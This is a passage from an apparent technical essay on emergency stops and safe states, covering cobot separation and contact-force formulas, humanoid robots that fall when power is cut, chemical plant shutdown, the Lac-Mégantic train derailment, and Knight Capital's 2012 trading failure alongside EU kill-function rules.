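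A conventional industrial arm can also work in a collaborative application if sensors make it stop in time. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* recommends this for some workplaces, because the average cobot is slower and less precise than a conventional robot and costs 50 to over 100 per cent more.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2 named four methods of collaboration but hardly explained them. ISO supplied the details in 2016 in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and moved most of its content into the 2025 edition. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces where each part went. The formula for the distance between person and robot is now in a binding annex. The limits on force and pressure are in an informative, non-binding annex, but the main text requires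 integrators to measure the forces and pressures of any contact, so they still need limits to compare the results with.

Hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting have their own clauses under collaborative applications. The fourth method, the monitored standstill, is now among the general safety functions, which makes sense because fenced robots use it too.

### Standing still, and moving by hand

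With a monitored standstill, the arm stops before the worker reaches it and holds its position under power, as in a category 2 stop. A safety function checks that it does not move. When the worker has taken the bracket and stepped back, the arm continues from where it stopped. This method is simple, but the arm also stands idle when somebody only walks past.

In hand guiding, the worker steers the arm directly, for example to lift a car door into place. Workers can't keep their distance from a machine they are holding, but an enabling device on the handle, like the one on a teach pendant, can stop the arm when they let go. The handle may also transmit vibration to the hand, and ISO links its clause on hand guiding to the European requirements on vibration.

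### The separation formula

Speed and separation monitoring lets the arm keep moving while people are nearby, provided that it could still stop before it reached them. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reproduces the formula from ISO/TS 15066 for the smallest permissible distance, S:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

In an invented example, the worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the worker at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes at a constant rate and stops in 0.3 seconds. The last column shows the same case with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds.

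| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person walks before the arm is at rest | 1.6 × (reaction time + 0.3) | 0.64 m | 0.80 m |
| Sr | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × reaction time | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| Ss | How far the arm moves while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C | Allowance for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor before the sensor detects it | Fixed | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
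| Zd + Zr | Uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the arm | Fixed | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| S | Smallest permissible distance | Sum | 1.19 m | 1.45 m |

Doubling the reaction time adds 26 centimetres, because the worker and the arm approach each other at 2.6 m/s for another tenth of a second. The worker's movement accounts for more than half of the total in both cases, so even a robot with perfect brakes would need to keep a considerable distance from the worker.

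The reaction time starts when the person moves, so *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, which uses a laser scanner to locate people, includes the delay before the controller receives the scanner's measurement. It also notes that the robot's position is typically uncertain by only 0.1 millimetres, which is negligible, whereas a low-resolution scanner may locate the person much less precisely.

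The assumed speed of the person matters just as much. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites speeds of 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand from ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards. A worker at a table is more likely to reach than to walk. At 2.0 m/s, the distance in the example rises from 1.19 to 1.35 metres.

Assuming a lower hand speed can make the required distance look much smaller. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. The arm moves at up to 0.3 m/s, the reaction time is 0.08 seconds, the stopping time is 0.15 seconds, and the allowances add up to 0.12 metres. If the arm brakes evenly, the formula gives about 0.35 metres, compared with 0.63 metres for a hand speed of 2.0 m/s. In trials with people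 who repeatedly entered the workspace, the researchers added up the time during which the arm was closer than the required distance. This total is useful for tuning a controller, but a safety function has to stop the arm as soon as the distance is too small.

### Slowing down before stopping

The required distance shrinks when the arm moves more slowly, because the arm needs less time to brake. If the arm in the example slows to 0.5 m/s and brakes equally hard, it stops in 0.15 seconds and the required distance falls to 0.79 metres. The controller can therefore slow the arm as the worker approaches and stop it only if the worker comes very close.

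*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a cell in which a horizontal laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and a surrounding warning field. The arm runs at full speed when both are empty. When a person is in the warning field, the arm's speed falls in proportion to their distance from the protective field as they approach it. The arm makes a monitored stop if they enter that field.

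Suppose the protective field ends 0.5 metres from the arm and the warning field ends at 1.5 metres. A worker 1 metre away is halfway through the warning field, so the arm moves at half speed, or 0.5 m/s. This is safe in the example, since the arm needs only 0.79 metres of separation at that speed. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, it would need the full 1 metre, and there would be too little separation if the worker came any closer. The designer would have to move both boundaries outwards by about 12 centimetres.

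Formulas of this kind usually assume that the person keeps walking at the same speed, so a worker who is already slowing down to pick up a bracket can cause a needless stop. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person and the arm will come during a worst-case stop. They tested two versions on a UR10e, an arm sold as a cobot, against a standard industrial module. The second version reduced the arm's average deviation from its planned path by 63 per cent compared with the first, which is good for the quality of the work. That figure does not show how many stops a factory would save by replacing the industrial module. The prediction also has to be right when a worker who was slowing down trips and falls forward.

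### Limits on contact

The arm cannot keep its distance from the worker during the handover itself. With the figures above, it must be at rest whenever the worker is within 0.46 metres, however slowly it would otherwise move. But to put the bracket in the worker's hand, it has to move where contact is possible.

Power and force limiting permits this if any contact stays below the limits set for the body part touched. ISO distinguishes transient contact, a brief impact after which the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the arm presses or clamps the body part for longer. The force and pressure limits for transient contact can be at least twice those for quasi-static contact.

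Zanella and colleagues derive the permissible speed from a simple model of a collision. The arm has an effective mass mR and the body part an effective mass mH, and the tissue between them acts as a spring with stiffness k. At the moment of greatest compression, the arm and the body part move at the same speed. Their combined momentum has not changed, but some of the arm's kinetic energy is now in the spring. That energy is ½mv², where v is the speed at impact and m is mR × mH / (mR + mH). A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force below F:

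v = F / √(k × m)

ISO/TS 15066 estimates the arm's effective mass, mR, as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load. If the arm has 20 kg of moving parts and carries 2 kg, mR is 12 kg. The specification sets the effective mass of a forearm at 2 kg, so the reduced mass, m, is about 1.7 kg. With a hypothetical force limit of 300 newtons and a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre, the arm may hit a free forearm at up to 1.15 m/s.

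In this example, the force peaks about 0.01 seconds after the first touch. A system that takes 0.1 seconds to react cannot prevent that peak, so the arm must be moving slowly enough before contact. Detecting the contact still helps, because the arm can then stop pushing.

A forearm trapped against the table is in much greater danger because it cannot recoil. Suppose the limit for sustained contact is half as high, at 150 newtons. If the designer changes only the limit in the formula, the permissible speed falls to 0.57 m/s. Zanella and colleagues object that ISO/TS 15066 adjusts the force limit for this case but leaves the masses unchanged, even though a clamped body part behaves as if it had infinite mass. With that correction, m becomes the robot arm's full 12 kg and the permissible speed drops to 0.22 m/s.

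The estimate of the arm's mass is also crude, because the effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the impact. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the standard estimate was often too cautious but missed a danger in some postures. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that the simple method allows contact forces above the permitted limits with heavy robots and is suitable only for blunt shapes. An integrator cannot rely on the calculation alone, which is a good reason for the 2025 edition to require measurements.

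If the arm always moves slowly enough for safe contact, it wastes time when nobody is near. To avoid this, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes controllers that switch methods depending on how close a person is. The arm at the table could move quickly while the worker is far away, slow down as the worker approaches, and come within half a metre of the worker only at a speed that is safe for contact.

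### The pain studies behind the limits

ISO/TS 15066 sets the limits at the onset of pain because it does not allow even slight injuries. Part of the data comes from a University of Mainz study by Melia and colleagues. They slowly pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person felt the pressure turn into slight pain. The probe was an aluminium block with rounded edges and a face 14 millimetres square.

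The study is large for its field, but it tested only one kind of contact. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) notes that the study's pressure limits apply only when a fairly narrow part of the robot clamps the body. The limits for impacts and for blunt surfaces came from a literature survey, and the paper calls them preliminary. ISO/TS 15066 also states that its data are limited and that new studies may change the values.

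Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people at 28 places on the body, using both impacts and slow pressure. For the impacts, they swung a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg at the participant, increasing its speed in steps of 0.05 m/s for most of the body and 0.01 m/s for the head, until the participant reported pain. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense their muscles beforehand. Physicians excluded the neck muscle because an impact there might have damaged nerves. Men and women had different pain thresholds in some parts of the body, so a limit that suits a group of men may allow impacts that hurt some of their female colleagues.

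Several other studies cannot settle that question because they tested only men. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) measured 90 Korean men at 15 places on the body, and *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) measured 40 men at 29 places.

Zanella and colleagues convert a pressure limit into a force limit by multiplying it by the contact area, so doubling the area doubles the permissible force and speed. The newest measurements cast doubt on this relationship. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (July 2026), Lucas, Behrens and colleagues tested it on the arms of 11 men. Just above the elbow, pain began on average at 20 newtons with a block 7 millimetres square, at 64 newtons with one of 14 millimetres and at only 32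 newtons with one of 24 millimetres. If pain had begun at the same pressure with the largest block as with the 14-millimetre one, it would have taken nearly 190 newtons.

The result surprised Lucas and colleagues, who cannot yet explain it. The group was small, the results varied widely, and the operator who increased the force by hand knew which block was in use. Other researchers should repeat the test before anyone changes the limits. Until then, integrators should hesitate to use a wider gripper as a reason to run the arm faster.

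A limit set at the onset of pain leaves some margin before an injury. Lucas and colleagues cite work by Behrens and Elkmann, who found that an injury takes about three times as much force as slight superficial pain. An integrator who sets the limit somewhat too high is therefore more likely to cause pain than an injury, at least with blunt parts.

### Resuming without a reset

A fenced robot needs a manual reset because the switch on its gate cannot detect whether a person is still inside. A scanner that monitors the floor around the arm can detect this, so in the cell with two fields, the arm returns to full speed without a manual reset when the warning field is empty.

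This saves a lot of time. Suppose someone comes near the arm 60 times a shift, for 10 seconds each time. If each visit stops the arm and a manual reset and restart take another 20 seconds, the factory loses 30 minutes of the arm's work per shift. With a monitored standstill and automatic resumption, it loses 10 minutes. If half the visitors only walk past at a distance where the arm can run at half speed, the loss falls to 7.5 minutes. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* also describes slowing down as an advantage mainly where people or objects are just passing by.

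This approach, however, depends more on the sensors, because a scanner that fails to detect people endangers the next person who reaches for a bracket. The system must therefore treat a lost signal as a detected person, and the scanner must cover every place from which someone could reach the arm. If a worker can crouch behind the table, out of the scanner's view, the robot must not restart just because the scanner detects no one, and the designer needs to add another sensor or a manual reset.

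Better detection of people can let a robot arm move faster, but it is harder to verify. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that factories typically set one constant speed, low enough for the worst possible collision at that workplace. It uses deep learning, a form of machine learning, to locate people so that the arm can speed up when they are far enough away. If the software fails to recognise someone in an unusual posture, it may fail every time that posture occurs. A second camera running the same software could also miss the person, so it would not be the independent second channel that a safety circuit normally relies on.

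The settings for the field boundaries also need protection. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition requires checksums, which reveal altered data, and protection against unauthorised changes to the settings of safety functions. These requirements are particularly relevant to *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, which uses records of where people stand to propose new boundaries that might save time or space. An aisle that was empty during the recording may be busy a month later, so someone has to check the proposed boundaries against the separation formula before using them.

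An AI agent could also pause and resume by itself. If a user opens a file in the folder that the agent is tidying, the host program could hold back all deletions there until the user closes the file. However, this would block the agent for hours if the user left the computer with a file open, and it would not protect a user who was looking at the folder without opening anything.

### The emergency stop as a separate backup

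The arm at the table still needs an emergency stop button. The scanner reacts to people who come too close, but it may not detect a bracket slipping out of the gripper or a hand caught between the arm and the table. The scanner might also have failed. Pressing the button must therefore stop the arm whatever the scanner reports.

The two stops also have to end differently. The arm can normally resume after a protective stop once the protective field is empty, but after an emergency stop it must wait for the usual reset and start command. Otherwise, a worker who pressed the button and stepped back from a malfunctioning arm would restart it by leaving the field.

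Neither stop necessarily frees a trapped hand. In a monitored standstill, the motors hold the arm in place, and after an emergency stop the brakes usually do. ISO standards therefore include clauses on moving the arm without drive power and require the instruction handbook to cover it. The integrator should make sure one person can move the arm this way quickly, because the trapped worker may be alone, with only one free hand.

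## Machines that become dangerous when the power goes

A conventional robot arm is bolted to the floor, so its brakes can hold it in place without power. A two-legged robot is not fixed to the floor, so it would fall even if brakes locked its joints. If someone presses the emergency stop while the robot is carrying a box along a warehouse aisle, a category 0 stop immediately cuts power to its motors and it falls over, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button.

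### Why a walking robot falls

With every step, a walking robot moves its centre of mass beyond the foot it is standing on, and it has to catch itself with the other foot. In a simple model, the centre of mass stays at height h and moves forward at speed v. To come to rest, the robot has to put its foot down this far ahead of its centre of mass:

d = v × √(h/g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 1 m/s, with the centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, d is 30 centimetres. If the power goes while the foot is in the air, the foot does not reach that point.

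*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group at the engineering association IEEE, lists the average humanoid robot at 163 cm and 66 kg. If a robot of that height falls stiffly, like a pole, from a lean of 5 degrees, it reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds, and its head lands at about 7 m/s. A bystander who needs one second to react has only about 0.2 seconds to get away.

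The stop also must not release the box. If the box weighs 14 kg and the robot holds it 40 cm in front of its own centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by 7 cm, and the robot leans back to compensate. If the gripper then lets go, the robot is left off balance, leaning too far back.

### Kneeling, standing still or falling

The designer could make the robot put the box down, kneel, and only then lose power, as in a category 1 stop. Kneeling is the best state to end in because a kneeling robot can be stable without power. But kneeling takes time, and the balance control has to work throughout. If a worker's sleeve has caught in the robot's elbow, the robot pulls the worker down as it kneels. Prather and Keller also warn that movements which keep a robot from falling can create new hazards, for example by swinging an arm into somebody.

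The usual backup for a category 1 stop is a timer that cuts the power. On the carriage, the timer could do this after half a second because the designer could allow for the coasting distance. A timer doesn't help much with a robot that is stuck halfway through kneeling, because the robot falls when the power is cut.

A second possibility is for the robot to stand still under power, as in a category 2 stop. Prather and Keller describe a robot that stops with both feet on the ground when somebody approaches, positioned to fall away from that person if the power fails. They suggest a safety zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for its speed, though only as an illustration of what a standard might require. The posture cannot protect everyone if people are on both sides of the robot.

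A robot can stop walking sooner than it can kneel, so the zone around it can be smaller if it only has to stand still. Suppose the robot walks at 1 m/s, takes one second to stop and another three to kneel. While it stops, it covers 0.5 metres and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 metres. Adding the robot's height of about 1.6 metres, in case it falls, means it has to begin stopping when the person is about 3.7 metres away. If it must also finish kneeling before anyone comes within reach of a fall, the distance rises to about 8.5 metres, which is more than the width of many warehouse aisles.

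The IEC's exception for emergency stops that leave the power on only partly fits a balancing robot, because the power must still go off safely if the machine moves when it should be at rest. A balancing robot constantly makes small movements, and it may have to take a step after a hard push. If the monitoring cuts the power then, the robot will fall.

The battery also limits how long a robot can stay standing after an emergency stop. ISO 13850 requires the stop to work "without any further intervention", but a robot that stands until its battery is empty needs somebody to come and help it. The designer could make the robot kneel while it still has enough charge.

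The last option is to let the robot fall, but in a chosen direction and as softly as possible. Prather and Keller mention soft contact points, a low centre of gravity, airbags, and overhead gantries that hold the robot up in hazardous areas. IEEE Spectrum's *Airbags Could Protect Humanoid Robots From Catastrophic Falls* notes that such protection must deploy in the short time between detecting the fall and hitting the ground. The article mainly discusses damage to the robot, and an airbag that protects the robot's head may do little to protect a child underneath it.

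A sensible design would probably combine all three. The robot would stop walking, kneel when it was safe, and switch off. It would use a controlled fall only if its balance control failed.

### Standards for balancing robots

No published ISO standard covers balancing robots in warehouses. MTA's *ISO NP 25785-1*, the proposal for a new standard, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not address industrial workplaces. According to Prather and Keller, the American standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08-1, is the only one whose scope does not exclude legged robots. It treats instability as the result of a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

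The new standard is ISO 25785-1, the first part of a planned series on the safety of "dynamically stable industrial mobile robots", which may move on legs, wheels or other means. ISO had a working draft in June 2025. A year later it listed the standard as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning that the committee had begun consultation on the text. The draft applies to robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A second part will cover integrating the robots into a workplace.

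The committee's hardest technical question is how to grade the reliability of balance control. A performance level is based on dangerous failures per hour, which suits component faults such as a contactor welding shut. But a humanoid can fall with every component working, because the floor was wet or somebody bumped into it. Prather and Keller conclude that performance levels are not enough for balance and that no standard tests for it exist yet. They recommend borrowing from the car industry, where ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without a failure.

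They also propose tests in which people push the robot, load it or make it fall on purpose. A maker would need about 3,000 successes in a row to claim a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, by the same arithmetic used earlier for a software stop. At five minutes each, these tests would take about 250 hours, and the result would hold only for the floors, loads and pushes tested.

Manufacturers disagree more about how close they are to solving the problem than about the problem itself. At the Automate trade show, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics, said of her industry, "We are silent with regards to safety." According to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, she added that the industry lacked even a basic red button that stops a robot.

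Some legged robots do have an emergency stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, part of the manual for the four-legged RBQ, shows a button on the robot's back and tells users to allow up to about 1 metre for a safety-related stop on flat ground, and more on slopes. The RBQ may also cut its motor power when its battery is low or it detects a fall. A humanoid has much farther to fall than a low four-legged robot, so the same solution would be less safe on a humanoid.

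The drive manufacturer Synapticon has built a safety system for a humanoid maker. Its *Humanoid Robot Safety* says that safe torque off "doesn't work on two legs" and that a humanoid has 30 or more axes to coordinate, compared with six or seven on an industrial arm. Synapticon's *Safety for Humanoid Robots* claims that its system can actively stabilise a robot even when the power fails. That would be an advance, but Synapticon sells the system, and buyers have no standard test for checking the claim.

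### Change the rules or keep people away

Synapticon argues that safety concepts based only on shutdown are no longer sufficient for two-legged robots. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a category 0 stop may cause a fall more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. On this view, an emergency stop should keep a humanoid powered and balanced.

The alternative is to keep people out of reach. If a fence stands further away than the robot can fall, a category 0 stop endangers nobody and the existing rules work unchanged. Prather and Keller call complete separation the obvious option while no dedicated standard exists, but they object to it as a lasting solution because it would severely limit what customers could do with humanoids. A humanoid behind a fence has to compete with conventional arms that are faster, stronger and more precise. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid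 Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by the industry supplier Novanta, describes these robots as already leaving the laboratory, so the commercial pressure to do without the fence is likely to grow.

Both sides agree that a fall is dangerous, but they disagree about whether a humanoid is safer if it keeps its power or loses it. The answer depends on how often its balance control fails and how often a faulty controller would move the robot dangerously. Until somebody can measure both rates, the case for separating people from the robot is stronger, because a fence protects them either way.

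ISO 13850, the general emergency stop standard, may not need to change. It already allows a predetermined shutdown sequence and lets an emergency stop start functions other than stopping. ISO 13850 is a type-B standard, and type-C standards such as ISO 25785-1 take precedence over it. ISO 25785-1 could therefore specify when a balancing robot may keep its power, without changing the rules for presses and conveyors.

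### Shutting down a process plant

Chemical engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Suppose two liquids react in a vessel and give off 200 kilowatts of heat, which cooling water carries away. The vessel holds 5,000 kg of liquid, and warming each kilogram by one degree takes 2 kilojoules. If all the pumps stopped but the reaction continued, the liquid would warm by 1.2 degrees a minute, or 30 degrees in 25 minutes. It would probably warm faster than that, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter.

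The plant therefore has to stop in a set order. First the feed valve closes, so that no new material arrives. The cooling and the stirrer keep running until the remaining material has reacted and the vessel is cool. The pumps can stop only after that.

Perez describes the layers of protection around such a process. Operators respond to alarms first. If a measurement crosses a set threshold, a safety instrumented system of sensors, logic and shutdown valves takes over and brings the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment are there in case that system fails too.

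Such a system commonly moves the plant towards its safe state when it loses power or a signal. The designer has to choose the right position for each valve separately. In the example, one spring would close the feed valve and another would open the cooling valve, letting water flow down from a raised tank. The plant can survive a power cut only until the tank empties, so somebody still has to refill it or restore the pumps. Perez compares this with an AI agent, which may leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent when it halts, so a clean stop has to close out each of them in turn.

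Automatic systems and trained operators can both fail to recognize when to act. In 2014, at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, alarms showed high pressure in the equipment. The operators blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. Four workers died when it escaped.

### The parked train at Lac-Mégantic

A machine can also become dangerous long after it has stopped. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about 11.5 kilometres from Lac-Mégantic. The train weighed about 10,290 tons and the slope was 0.92 per cent, so gravity pulled it downhill with a force of about 95 tons.

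The locomotives' air brakes and the hand brakes together kept the train from moving. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* says the engineer set seven hand brakes, although the railway's minimum for a train of that length was nine. The railway also instructed crews not to depend on the air brakes. The engineer tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test could not show whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train.

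He left one locomotive running so that its compressor would keep the air brakes supplied. Later that night, the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, following railway instructions. This put out the fire but also stopped the compressor, and air began to leak from the brakes. The locomotive's recorder shows what followed, with pressures in pounds per square inch (psi).

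| Time | Pressure in the brake pipe | Pressure in the locomotive brakes | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:58 | 95 | 69 | The locomotive shuts down |
| 00:06 | 94 | 70 | The brake pipe starts to lose pressure |
| 00:14 | 79 | 69 | The locomotive brakes start to weaken |
| 00:58 | 32 | 27 | The train starts to roll |
| 01:15 | 16 | 14 | The train reaches 65 mph (105 km/h) and derails |

The derailment in the centre of Lac-Mégantic released about 6 million litres of oil. Forty-seven people died in the fire and explosions.

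The train's fail-safe brakes did not prevent this. Each car carries its own reservoir of air, and a valve applies the car's brakes when pressure in the brake pipe drops enough, so a broken pipe stops the train. But the engineer had released these automatic brakes after parking, and the air then leaked out so slowly that they did not come on again. Switching off the breakers did not apply them either when the Transportation Safety Board repeated that step on a similar train.

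Hand brakes need no air. In another of the Board's tests, setting 18 of them instead of seven took eight minutes longer.

### Pressing the button without considering the effects

The humanoid, the reactor and the train each need a safe state that somebody designs in advance, the machine reaches in steps, and something maintains afterwards. This makes it harder to meet ISO 13850's requirement that a person can press the button without considering the effects. The firefighters at Nantes acted in much the way that clause is meant to allow. They saw a fire, followed the instructions and shut the engine down. Doing so without understanding the brakes would have been safe if the hand brakes the engineer had set about an hour earlier had been able to hold the train alone.

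A machine can still meet the demand if one press starts the whole sequence, whatever the machine is doing, and nobody is within reach of the hazards while the sequence runs. The machine must also stay in its final state without energy, or an alarm must call for help well before the energy runs out. A humanoid can meet these conditions today if it works behind a fence that is far enough away, but not yet if it walks among people, because a press in the middle of a step may make it fall on somebody.

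On a process plant, a button can start an automatic shutdown sequence, so the person pressing it does not have to remember the order of the valves. The designer may still be unable to make that sequence safe in every plant condition, which is a good reason to let qualified operators decide whether to start it.

Perez reports that after Lac-Mégantic, Canada's transport ministry also ordered railways to protect the cabs of unattended locomotives from unauthorised entry. It prohibited them from leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track while it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. A qualified engineer who had stayed with the train could have set more hand brakes or started another locomotive, though a locked cab would not have stopped the fire or the leak.

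## Stopping trading software: Knight Capital and the European kill function

Software that trades shares can leave a danger behind when it stops, as the locomotive did at Lac-Mégantic. The program sends an exchange orders, which are offers to buy or sell. The firm can cancel an order until somebody accepts it. After that the firm owns the shares or owes them to someone, and switching off the program does not change that.

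### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital, a broker based in New Jersey, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split each incoming "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. On 1 August SMARS went out of control. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

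The eight servers that ran SMARS still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the parent order was complete.

Knight then wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August 2012. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, a yes-or-no marker on each order. In the days before the launch, a technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

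When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the server bought 100 at a time, it should have stopped after ten purchases, but it kept buying. SMARS generated millions of child orders from 212 parent orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 trades a second.

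Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find the cause, while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Returning to the previous version is a common response when new software malfunctions, but incoming orders still carried the flag that activated Power Peg in the old version. The seven servers then began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

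By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It was also short about $3.15 billion in another 74 stocks, meaning it had sold shares it did not have and would need to buy them. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute SMARS ran.

ISO 13850 places inspection between the stop and the reset. Knight's staff instead tried to inspect and repair the system while it was running, so each wrong guess about the fault lost the firm money.

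### The missing controls

The SEC found that Knight's technology staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. They had to weigh interrupting the firm's business against letting a fault they did not yet understand continue. ISO tries to spare people that kind of decision when they use an emergency stop button.

However, most of the SEC's criticism concerns automatic controls. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, but those checks could not catch the extra orders that SMARS created. Knight also capped the price of many orders, but not of the 212 that led to the extra orders, because those had arrived before the market opened.

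The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. If the final positions of $6.65 billion had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic block at that limit would have prevented nearly all of the loss.

Knight's main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades had happened. It raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. Its most serious weakness was that it fell behind when trading was heavy. A runaway program causes heavy trading and so delays the monitor just when staff need it, which a designer of safety circuits would call a common cause failure.

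One of Knight's trading groups already used strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. In October 2011, leftover test data had caused another Knight system to issue faulty quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders.

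### The American rule

The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control over these checks. It must also review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

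In machine terms, the rule requires a guard, and it does not mention a kill switch. The SEC reasoned that a broker's general duty to manage its risks includes having guidance on disconnecting. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) accepts manual checks only if people handle the order by hand throughout, for example on a paper ticket. If any electronic system helps to execute the trade, the checks must be automatic. This is reasonable given the speed of trading, since a person who took ten seconds to react would have let through about 15,000 of Knight's trades.

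### The European kill function

European law requires firms that trade by algorithm to have both preventive safeguards and an emergency stop. Under Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues as an emergency measure.

"Any or all" means that the function must be able to cancel the orders of one faulty algorithm and leave the rest, so the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for every order. As with an emergency stop's span of control, too wide a stop can add risk. If one algorithm buys shares while another sells futures to offset the risk, cancelling the orders of both could leave the firm with shares and no protection against a fall in their price.

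The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, says in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm with several trading systems does not need one button for all of them. The firm may combine switches with procedures, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset, immediately. ISO 13850 is stricter because it requires a single action. A firm that has to telephone three trading desks could formally meet ESMA's test but still lose a minute making the calls.

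The regulation lets the firm decide who may use the kill function. The firm's compliance staff, who check that it obeys the law, must have direct access to the function or be in constant contact with someone who does. Regulators and trading venues must always be able to reach the people who monitor the trading. The firm must also limit the number of people with critical access to its systems. Anyone on a factory floor may press the emergency stop, but an outsider who wants a trading program stopped has to ask the firm. Restricting access is defensible because the designer of a kill function cannot make every use of it harmless, but it means that someone with access has to be awake and reachable whenever the program runs.

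Cancelling orders does not stop the program that sends them. If a router sends 1,000 orders a second, another 1,000 may be outstanding one second after someone cancels everything. The regulation therefore also requires firms to have arrangements for shutting the algorithm down without causing disorderly trading. It is sensible to block new orders before cancelling the old ones.

Some stops must be automatic. After a set number of repeated executions, a control must disable the trading system until a designated staff member re-enables it, much as a stopped machine must be reset before it can restart. For other unexpected activity, the monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds. At Knight's rate, more than 7,000 trades would have gone through in that time.

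Another required control, a limit on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange, could obstruct the kill function because cancellations count as messages. A firm that tries to cancel 50,000 orders at once could exceed its own limit, so it has to design the two controls together. ISO 13850 resolves such conflicts by giving the emergency stop priority over other functions.

### Testing and supervision

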